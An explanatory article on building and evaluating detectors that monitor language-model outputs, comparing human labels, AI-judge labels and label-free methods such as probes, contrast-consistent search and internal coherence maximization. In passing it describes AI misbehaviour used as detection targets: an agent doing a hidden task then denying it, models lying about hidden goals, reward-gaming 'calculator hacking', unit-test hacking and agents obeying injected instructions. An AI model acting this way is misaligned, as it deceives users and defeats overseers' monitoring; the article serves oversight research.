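# What human labels add to AI oversight detectors, compared with label-free methods

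## Detectors, labels and the scores that compare them

A large language model is a program that writes text, and some of what it writes is false, abusive or dishonest. These models produce far more text than people could read, so the companies that run them oversee it with detectors. A detector is any procedure that gives a model's output a score for one fault. The operator chooses a threshold, and when an output scores above it, the system may block the reply, pass it to a slower and more expensive check, or send it to a person for review.

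Many detectors learn to recognise a fault from labelled examples, which are outputs already marked as faulty or sound. Paying people to label examples is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for alternatives. Some detectors use no labels. Many others use labels that come from another model or follow from how the example was created. Whether human labels add enough to justify their price depends on the fault, the kind of detector and the measure of performance.

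### Hallucination, toxicity and deception

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that the available evidence does not support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, treats hallucination as relative to a body of evidence. For example, a summary may contain a true sentence that its source document does not support. That sentence is a fault only if the summary is being tested for faithfulness to the document rather than for factual accuracy. Labellers therefore need to know which evidence to check against before they start.

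Toxicity is abusive, hateful, threatening or demeaning language, such as a reply that calls the user an idiot for asking. The standard research tool for detecting it became Perspective API, a free detector that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to drive people out of the discussion. But the instructions for the people who labelled the training data required only one of these conditions, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, so the detector was trained on a broader definition than the public one.

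Deception is harder to define because it depends on what the model believes as well as what it writes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. A model that gets a date wrong is not deceiving in this sense, nor is one that states a known falsehood without aiming to mislead. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use a target that is easier to label, the "knowing falsehood", which is a statement the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Suppose an AI agent, a model that can run commands and use tools, has carried out a hidden task alongside the job its user gave it. When the user asks whether it did anything else, it answers "No."

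Belief also needs a working definition. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once the experimenter removes a pressure to lie, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. In one of their tests, two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it and is therefore lying. Nobody could label both denials correctly from the text alone.

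### Probes, judges and fine-tuned classifiers

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state instead of its text. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, the activations. One layer's list for one token is a vector **h**, typically with several thousand entries. The simplest probe is logistic regression on that vector:

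p = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total to a score p between 0 and 1. To train it, the developer runs labelled examples through the language model, records the activation vectors, and adjusts the weights **w** and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss. That loss is −log p for a faulty example and −log(1 − p) for a sound one, so confident mistakes add the most to it. Training the probe does not change the language model.

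A reply has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores. It can average them, take the highest, or learn how much weight to give each token. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) takes the highest score within each name, date or citation, because a single wrong digit can make a date false.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the output with written instructions and returns a verdict. It needs no training for the task. For example, the toxicity prompt in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of toxic content and sets a scoring scale from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (severely toxic). In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used judges to detect conversations in which a model's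 answer could have serious consequences. Refusals were common on this material, so the researchers gave the judge two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and computed a score from the judge's probabilities for the two.

A fine-tuned classifier also starts from a language model. The developer replaces the last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with a classification layer and retrains the model on labelled examples. The model can adapt to the task far more than a probe can, but according to Belikova and Rykov it needs substantially more labels.

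Running costs differ even more than training costs. A judge or a fine-tuned classifier has to process the whole text with a second model, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than language-model classifiers. Google DeepMind now uses probes in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. However, a company that rents a closed model cannot see its activations. It can run the text through an open model and probe that instead, but the probe then reads the open model's activations rather than the closed model's.

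### Where the labels come from

A label-free method is a detector that its developer builds without labels for the task at hand. Some measure how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, on the theory that the spread grows when the model is making something up. Others prompt the model about its own answer. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues append "Did you respond truthfully?" and take the log-probability of the model admitting it was untruthful minus that of it denying this. A prompted judge is also label-free when it is used directly as the detector, although a person still has to write down what counts as a fault.

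Constructed labels come from how the examples were made. Hollinsworth and colleagues took conversations that already contained a designated truthful or deceptive answer, added the question "Did you answer accurately?" and filled in "Yes" or "No". The label follows logically, since "Yes" after a deceptive answer is a lie and so is "No" after a truthful one. For hallucination, a researcher can plant known errors in a correct text, as Obeso and colleagues did with passages from Wikipedia. Such labels take little effort to produce and are nearly always right. However, the examples may carry traces of how they were made, and Belikova and Rykov warn that success on synthetic errors may not transfer to the errors models make unprompted.

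An AI-judge label is a verdict from a model prompted to act as a judge, kept as training data. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or citation in a long answer and mark it as supported or not. Running that search on every answer a model gives would be too expensive. A probe trained on the verdicts takes almost no compute to run, but it also learns to repeat the judge's mistakes.

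Crowd labels come from people without special training who follow written instructions. On the rating screen in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), for example, the rater reads one comment, checks it against short definitions of categories such as insults, threats and profanity, and picks a level of toxicity. In one version, the rater has to give the judgement that a non-binary person would make, which shows that a toxicity label can depend on whose view it records.

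Expert labels come from people with relevant training. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental distress. They agreed on whether a reply was acceptable between 71% and 77% of the time. Every evaluation must treat some label as correct, and this is called the gold label, whatever its source. When experts disagree this often, a detector that disagrees with the gold label may still agree with a competent clinician.

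Supervised detectors are trained on labels, but in recent work those labels often don't come from people. GPT-4o wrote the training examples for the probes of McKenzie and colleagues and also labelled the test sets, and people checked only subsets. Obeso and colleagues had one person check 50 of Claude's labels, and the two agreed on 84%. The 163,016 transcripts of Hollinsworth and colleagues have mostly constructed labels, which AI judges then filtered. The estimate that 0.74% of those labels are wrong comes from a comparison with another model, Claude Fable 5. When one of these supervised detectors beats a label-free method, the result is evidence that labels help, but it doesn't show whether a person had to write them. A buyer of human labels needs to compare them with cheaper constructed or AI-written labels, as well as with no labels.

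### AUROC, balanced accuracy and recall

The commonest measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random faulty output scores higher than a random sound one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a faulty output and S⁻ that of a sound one. Suppose two faulty outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs, five are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

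AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient for research, but an operator using a detector in practice has to pick one. Balanced accuracy does use a threshold, and averages the share of faulty outputs and the share of sound outputs that the detector classifies correctly. When faults are rare, plain accuracy is misleadingly high for a detector that never flags anything. If one in 1,000 outputs is faulty, that detector has an accuracy of 99.9% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

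Recall at a fixed false-positive rate comes closest to measuring what an operator cares about. Recall is the share of faulty outputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of sound outputs, and then measures recall.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at a strict threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. AUROC averages over all pairs, so a few sound outputs with very high scores barely lower it, but those few determine where a strict threshold must be set. Gao also counted false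 alarms per task, over ten attempts at each. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate on each of ten independent checks raises at least one false alarm in about 40% of sound tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Setting the threshold requires its own labels, even for a detector trained without any. Suppose the operator scores m independent outputs known to be sound and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)^m. To bring that chance below 5%, the operator needs 59 sound examples for a 5% false-positive rate and 299 for a 1% rate.

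### When faults are rare

None of these measures depends on how common the fault is, which strongly affects how useful an alarm is. If 1 in 1,000 of 100,000 outputs is faulty, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag about 90 outputs and wrongly flag about 999.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
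| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Balanced accuracy is (90% + 99%) / 2 = 94.5%. If the detector's score is a bare yes or no, its AUROC is 0.945 as well. Yet only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right. That share, the precision, is about 8%. With p for the share of outputs that are faulty,

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate).

The same detector would have a precision of 99% on a test set that is half faulty and half sound, as many are. If only 1 in 1,000 items were faulty, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of its flags to be right.

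Misbehaviour is often rarer than one in 1,000. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used GPT-5 graders to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave in real conversations. Most kinds of misbehaviour occurred roughly 1 to 100 times per 100,000 turns. One kind of cheating, "calculator hacking", occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. At that rate, about 3% of the example detector's flags would be correct. Some hallucinations are far more common. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. If one output in five were wrong, 96% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

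How much low precision matters depends on what happens to flagged outputs. If they were blocked automatically, the detector in the table would stop 11 sound outputs for every faulty one, and most operators would switch it off. The detector works well as a first filter, because a slower check would then need to cover only 1,089 outputs instead of 100,000, and those would still include nine tenths of the faulty ones.

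Rarity also makes faults slow to label. People would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 100 faulty ones. They could read only the outputs that the detector flags, but they would mostly collect faults it already catches.

Anyone considering buying human labels therefore needs to know three things. The first is how large the gap is between the best detector with human labels and the best one without them, at a false-positive rate the operator can accept. Researchers often report how much of this gap a label-free method recovers. The second is how many labels it takes to close the gap. The third is how much those labels cost, including the cost of finding enough faulty examples to label.

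## Setting up a fair comparison between labelled and label-free detectors

To fairly measure the gap between labelled and label-free detectors, an evaluator follows six steps: fix the task and data, choose a floor, choose a ceiling, give the detectors the same inputs, hold out a test set, and report the gap. Mistakes in these steps can make labels look more or less valuable than they are.

### The task, the floor and the ceiling

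The evaluator first defines the task by writing down what counts as a fault, what evidence settles it, and whether the detector scores whole answers or smaller pieces such as single dates. Every detector then has to score the same outputs, which published studies rarely allow. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors whose original papers had used different models, datasets and prompts. They generated a fresh set of answers for each model and dataset and ran the detectors on those answers.

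The gold labels can also bias the comparison. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark each answer against reference answers, and used these marks both to train the supervised detectors and to test all the detectors. A supervised detector can therefore gain points for repeating GPT-4o-mini's consistent mistakes, while a label-free method loses points for being right, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Someone deciding whether to buy human labels should have people label at least the test set.

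The floor is the score available without the method under test. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing gives 50%. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses more demanding floors, including the scores of a zero-shot prompt (asking the model the question without examples) and a probe with random weights. When an operator is deciding whether to buy a detector, the best floor is the score of whatever they would otherwise run.

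The supervised ceiling is the score of the same kind of detector when it is trained on gold labels from the target task. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tested contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels by requiring opposite scores for "Yes" and "No" answers to the same question. Their ceiling was logistic regression on the same activations, with labels for at most 600 training questions per dataset. More labels might have raised this ceiling, so it is hard to interpret a ceiling without knowing how many labels were used. A buyer will also want to compare the best labelled detector of any kind with the best label-free one, but that comparison mixes the effect of labels with differences in detector size and design.

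The detectors also need equal access to the model, for the same reason. Black-box detectors read only text, grey-box detectors also use the model's token probabilities, and white-box detectors read its activations. If a labelled probe beats a label-free method that uses only text, the advantage may come from the activations rather than the labels. Li and colleagues stored all three kinds of data once and let each detector read only what its method required. They also recorded running time, because some label-free methods need several extra answers to every question.

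Finally, the evaluator sets aside test examples that play no part in building or choosing a detector. Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for choosing settings (validation) and 20% for testing. Even picking the best of several finished detectors on the test set inflates the chosen detector's score. If ten detectors have a true accuracy of 80% and make unrelated mistakes, the best one on 200 examples will score about 84% on average.

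### Gap recovered

With U for the label-free score, F for the floor and C for the supervised ceiling,

gap recovered = (U − F) / (C − F).

The ratio is 0 if the method matches the floor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to measure how well a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, with the weaker model's own score as the floor.

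The choice of floor can greatly change how much of the gap a label-free method appears to recover. In the experiments of Burns, Ye and colleagues, contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy, and the ceiling was 83.7%. The method recovered 63% of the gap when the floor was guessing (50%), but 40% when the floor was zero-shot prompting (62.8%). Adjusting the prompting threshold raised prompting's accuracy to 67.2%, and from that floor the same method recovered only 24%.

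The ratio becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the floor, because dividing by a small C − F magnifies any error in U. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), the floor and ceiling were about 21 points apart, so an uncertainty of 0.9 points in accuracy became 4.2 points in gap recovered. If they had been 2 points apart, the same uncertainty would have become 45 points. Errors in the floor and ceiling add further uncertainty.

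The ratio is sometimes meaningless. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes a test of common sense on which the weak model scored 89.4% and the supposed ceiling 89.1%. The researchers left the gap recovered blank. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), the researchers found that differences in the ratio between weak models were not very informative, and they relied on plain accuracy.

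A good report gives the scores of the floor, the label-free method and the ceiling, with their margins of error, before it gives the share of the gap that the label-free method recovers. It should also use the measure that matters in operation. Suppose the three have AUROCs of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, and catch 5%, 20% and 60% of faults at a 1% false-positive rate. The label-free method recovers 80% of the gap in AUROC but only 27% of the gap in recall, and an operator who bought labels would catch three times as many faults.

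### Labels hidden in label-free results

Many results that researchers describe as label-free still depend on labels, most often to choose a probe's direction. A probe trained without labels can sort statements into two groups, but its training does not establish which group is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and kept the better one, though they also describe a way to choose the direction without labels in principle. Canavan and colleagues chose the direction with the higher AUROC. Keeping the better of two directions barely inflates a score on a large test set. With 400 questions, a useless probe would average 52% instead of 50%. The choice of direction matters more in practice, because an operator who picks the wrong one turns a probe that is right 70% of the time into one that is right only 30% of the time.

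Labels also help researchers choose which layer of the model to read. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on a set of school mathematics problems, and they needed the correct answers to find it. HaloScope is designed to learn from unlabelled answers, but Li and colleagues used labels to choose the direction, the number of components to keep (up to 15) and one of 17 thresholds. Their overview of methods also lists a detector called MIND as unsupervised, although the version they tested trains on labelled answers, so a reader relying on that list would mistake a supervised score for a label-free one.

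Prompt tuning can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. For zero-shot prompting with an adjusted threshold, Burns, Ye and colleagues found that accuracy varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of nine prompts would beat the average by about 9 points, more than twice the advantage of contrast-consistent search over prompting. A developer who reports only the best prompt has used labels to find it. The researchers avoided this by averaging over all their prompts.

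Their threshold adjustment used no individual labels, but it did rely on knowing the proportion of each label. They moved the threshold until half the answers came out as "Yes", which worked because they had balanced the datasets. On real traffic with one faulty output in 1,000, the same rule would flag half of all outputs.

Another hidden use of labels is deciding when to stop training. A strong model that trains for too long on a weak model's labels starts to copy the weak model's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues measured the gain from "cheating" by stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked. The gap recovered rose by about 5 points for predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, and by 15 points on standard language tasks. They did not count this as a valid method. They also disclosed that they had checked results against the true labels many times during development, but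 they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

These small uses of labels can account for most of a method's success. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) retested methods that train on error-prone labels from sources such as keyword rules. The methods' developers had used clean labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without those clean labels, the methods barely beat the error-prone labels themselves. With more than about 10 clean labels per class, training directly on them usually worked better than using them for tuning.

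A fair comparison should count every label each method uses. If a label-free method needs 20 labels for tuning, it should be compared with a detector trained on those 20. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) describes a similar test for models trained on weak labels. It divides the error of a model trained on the few available gold labels by the error of the model trained on weak labels. If the ratio is below 1, the developer should train on the gold labels instead.

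A label-free method can still benefit from human labels if the language model was trained on them. Burns, Ye and colleagues tested one model, T0, that had been trained on nine of their ten datasets, including some of the test examples. With the adjusted threshold, prompting T0 scored 90.5%, the same as its supervised ceiling, and the researchers left T0 out of their averages. Chat models raise a milder form of the problem, because their developers have trained them on human judgements of good and bad replies. Canavan and colleagues avoided this by using models that had only been trained to predict text. An operator can reasonably use a chat model, since its training has already been done. But success with a chat model does not show that human labels were unnecessary, and it may not carry over to a fault that the developer's labellers never considered.

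### How many labels checking needs

Training labels set a detector's weights, calibration labels set its direction and threshold, and test labels measure how well it works. A label-free method removes only the need for training labels. Without calibration or test labels, an operator could not tell a working detector from a useless one. Each set of labels needs its own examples, because a detector will look better than it is on examples used to build or adjust it.

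Fixing the direction is cheap. Suppose a probe is right on 70% of examples when its direction is correct. The operator labels some random examples and picks the direction that agrees with the majority. With 15 labels, the chance of choosing correctly is

Pr(at least 8 of 15 agree) = Σₖ₌₈¹⁵ C(15, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.95,

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of 15. A probe that is right 90% of the time needs only three labels for the same confidence. One that is right 60% of the time needs about 65, and one at 55% needs about 270, though few operators would want to use it.

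Measuring accuracy takes more. For an accuracy a measured on n random examples, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

If a detector scores 80% accuracy on 200 labelled test examples, the margin of error is 5.5 points either way. Cutting it to 2 points takes about 1,540 labels. Recall is harder to measure because only faulty examples count. If 20 of the 200 are faulty and the detector catches 16, its measured recall is 80%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

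That range comes from the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula tends to give margins that are too narrow with fewer than a few hundred examples. In their simulations with 100 examples, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a detector gets all of 20 examples right, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

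To compare two detectors, the evaluator should test both on the same examples and analyse the differences example by example. Suppose one detector is 80% accurate and the other 75%, with only the first right on 10% of examples and only the second right on 5%. With 200 shared examples, the margin of error on the 5-point difference is 5.3 points, compared with 8.2 if each detector had its own 200. Even the shared test is slightly too small to show which detector is better, but about 230 examples would be just enough.

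A strict threshold needs the most calibration labels. Suppose the operator has 1,000 random outputs known to be sound and sets the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, so that it flags 1% of them. The false-positive rate on new outputs will differ somewhat from 1%, because another 1,000 examples would have given a different threshold. If the threshold is at the tenth-highest score, the true rate follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution, and if it is at the eleventh, Beta(11, 990). Together, their central 95% ranges run from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, or about 500 to 1,800 false alarms per 100,000 sound outputs.

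*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial on setting thresholds with guaranteed error rates, recommends about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. Its main example uses a target error rate of 10%, and at that target 1,000 examples typically keep the true rate between 8% and 12%. At a target of 1%, the same number leaves the true rate uncertain by nearly a factor of two. Keeping it between 0.8% and 1.2% would take about 9,500 sound examples.

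The stricter rule from the previous section, which sets the threshold at the highest score among 299 sound outputs, needs far fewer calibration examples. However, its false-positive rate will average only about 0.33%, so the detector will miss faults it could have caught at the allowed rate of 1%. All these calculations assume that the calibration examples are a random sample of the outputs the detector will meet. If users start asking about something new, resetting the threshold will require new labels.

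### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Sometimes an operator needs only a rate, such as the share of a model's answers that are false. An AI judge can label thousands of answers cheaply, but its estimate will be wrong if it makes more mistakes in one direction than the other. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure that bias and subtract it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate as

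θ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Ŷᵢ − (1/m) Σⱼ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ).

Here Ŷ is the judge's verdict and Y is the person's. Both equal 1 for a faulty output and 0 for a sound one. The first sum covers n outputs that only the judge has labelled, and the second covers m outputs that both have labelled.

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 outputs. The operator draws another 200 at random and has people label them too. The judge flags 26 of these (13%), but people find 18 faulty (9%). The judge therefore overestimates the rate by 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 12% − 4% = 8%.

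The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the people disagree, as well as on the size of the bias. Suppose that 11 of the judge's 26 flags are wrong and that it misses 3 faulty outputs. With 14 disagreements in 200, the correction is itself uncertain, and the result is hardly more precise than the human labels alone. A tuned version does better by giving the judge less weight:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂ₙ − p̂ₘ),

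where Ȳ is the fault rate that people find, and p̂ₙ and p̂ₘ are the shares the judge flags in the large and small sets. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The best value is the covariance of Y and Ŷ divided by the variance of Ŷ, multiplied by n/(n + m). In this example it is about 0.55.

| Estimate | Fault rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.0% | ±0.6 points |
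| 200 human labels alone | 9.0% | ±4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.0% | ±3.7 points |
| Tuned version | 8.5% | ±3.0 points |

The judge's own margin of error is the narrowest and the most misleading, because it leaves out the judge's bias. The tuned estimate is as precise as one from about 350 human labels, so with the machine labels the operator needs roughly 150 fewer human labels.

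The saving depends on the quality of the judge. Chen and colleagues tested the method on three pairs of chat models, each with 414 to 494 human votes for the better of two replies. They revealed a random 10% of the votes and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to judge the rest. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected 90% interval missed the true result in all 1,000 random splits of the data. The tuned intervals contained it about 90% of the time, so the correction removed the bias, but they were 27 to 30 points wide. By the usual formula, 45 human votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so judges this weak added no precision.

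The human-labelled outputs must be a random sample. If people label only what the judge flags, they will find its false alarms but none of the faults it misses, and the corrected rate will be too low. Even a random sample may be too small to include rare faults. If one output in 1,000 is faulty, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no faults, in which case the labels can't be used to estimate how many faults the judge misses.

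## Getting labels from the model itself

A developer who does not want to pay for training labels can try to get them from a language model. Learning to predict text also teaches a model a good deal about which statements are true, which calculations are right and which replies people find helpful. But this information is hard to extract. A base model, trained only to predict text, often does little better than guessing when asked directly whether an answer is correct.

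Contrast-consistent search and internal coherence maximization are the two main ways to get labels from the model itself. Contrast-consistent search looks for the answers in the model's activations, while internal coherence maximization has the model label a whole set of examples so that the labels fit together. Both replace some of the missing human labels with the logical rule that a statement and its opposite cannot both be true.

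### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues start with yes-or-no questions that nobody has labeled with the correct answer. For each question, the developer writes out both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of these must be true, but the developer does not need to know which. The developer runs both through the model and records the activation vector at the last token, written φ(x⁺) for the "Yes" version and φ(x⁻) for the "No" version.

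The two vectors differ partly because one statement is true and the other false, and partly because they end in different words. A probe that recognised only the last word would give opposite answers to every pair, just as a perfect truth detector would. To prevent this, the developer normalises the vectors:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average of all the "Yes" vectors and μ⁻ the average of all the "No" vectors. Both groups then average zero, so the last word no longer sets them apart.

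The probe is the same kind of formula as logistic regression, p(x) = σ(**θ** · φ̃(x) + b), but it learns from a loss that contains no labels. For each question, the loss is the sum of two terms:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so it is zero for a probe that always outputs 0.5. The confidence term penalises that probe, but it is zero for a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0. The total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, 0.25 for two probabilities of 0.5, and 1 for two of 0. To answer a new question, the developer averages the probe's two estimates that the answer is "Yes", p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2.

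A probe that swaps true and false can have just as low a loss. A few labels can settle which group is true, as the previous section showed, and in principle so can logic. Joining one statement from each group with "and" produces a false statement, so the group where the probe places it should be the false one. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used such conjunctions to make the method fully unsupervised.

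On the datasets that Burns, Ye and colleagues used, the truth was easy to find. Training on a single pair of statements was sometimes enough. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, slightly above the 71.2% from training on each task separately. A simpler method, which takes the direction along which the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) vary most, averaged 70.1%. Truth therefore seems to have been salient in these data, meaning that the model represents it strongly.

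The probe also stayed accurate when a prompt misled the model. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have confused it, which weakens the result as evidence about lying. Burns, Ye and colleagues did not test models that were actively deceiving anyone. They also point out that the method can work only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while reading it.

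Results varied widely between models. On GPT-J, the probe scored 61.7%, compared with 78.1% for a probe trained on gold labels. GPT-J was the only one of the six models with the "decoder-only" design of today's chatbots, which has no separate part for reading the input.

### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gets labels from the model's predictions instead of its activations. Its algorithm, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels in which the base model can easily predict each label from the others. The developer then trains the model on those labels or puts them in its prompt as examples.

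Let D be a set of examples x with proposed labels y. Its mutual predictability is

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

To compute one term, the developer prompts the model with all the other examples and their labels, followed by example i and the words "I think this Claim is". The developer then adds the model's probability for the proposed label, "True" or "False", to the sum. The total is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognises.

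Labelling everything "True" is also a pattern, and an easy one to predict. The algorithm therefore counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j),

where c(i, j) is 1 if the labels of examples i and j contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The full score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The researchers started with 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

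They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing without doing the work. There are 16 ways to label the four statements, but only four are consistent, because statements 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do 3 and 4. Two of those four are mixed, for instance labelling both honesty and test hacking as more harmless, and the model would predict each label poorly from the rest. If it gave each label in a mixed set a 30% chance, P(D) would be 4 × ln 0.3 = −4.8. In the other two sets, either honesty and correct code are both more harmless, or lying and hacking are. The model has learned what "harmless"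 means, so it gives the first of these a higher probability. If it gave each label in that set a 90% chance, P(D) would be −0.4. The wording of the task therefore determines which side is "True", which contrast-consistent search does not determine.

Checking every possible labelling is impossible for a realistic dataset, since 1,000 yes-or-no examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. The algorithm builds up a good one gradually:

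1. Label a few random examples at random (usually eight) and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example. It may already have a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled examples that are logically linked to labelled ones are 100 times as likely to come up.
3. Put the current labelled examples in the prompt and give the new example the label that the model finds most likely.
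4. Repair contradictions. For each contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Compare the new score with the old one. If it has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen by an amount d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), and otherwise undo it.
6. Return to step 2.

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. At the first step, the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5, but by the thousandth step the chance is only 2%. The search can therefore escape from a poor set of labels early on, and later it rarely accepts changes that make the score this much worse. In tests with 128 examples, it took two to four steps per example on average.

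Even when the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected the labels.

### Accuracy compared with gold, crowd and AI labels

Wen and colleagues tested the algorithm with Llama 3 base models on three tasks that resemble a detector's work. On GSM8K, the model judges whether worked solutions to school mathematics problems are correct. On TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. On Alpaca, it judges which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. Each training set had 2,000 to 2,600 examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained on each kind of label, and for contrast-consistent search on the same tasks.

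| Task | Gold labels | Crowd labels | GPT-4o labels | Internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

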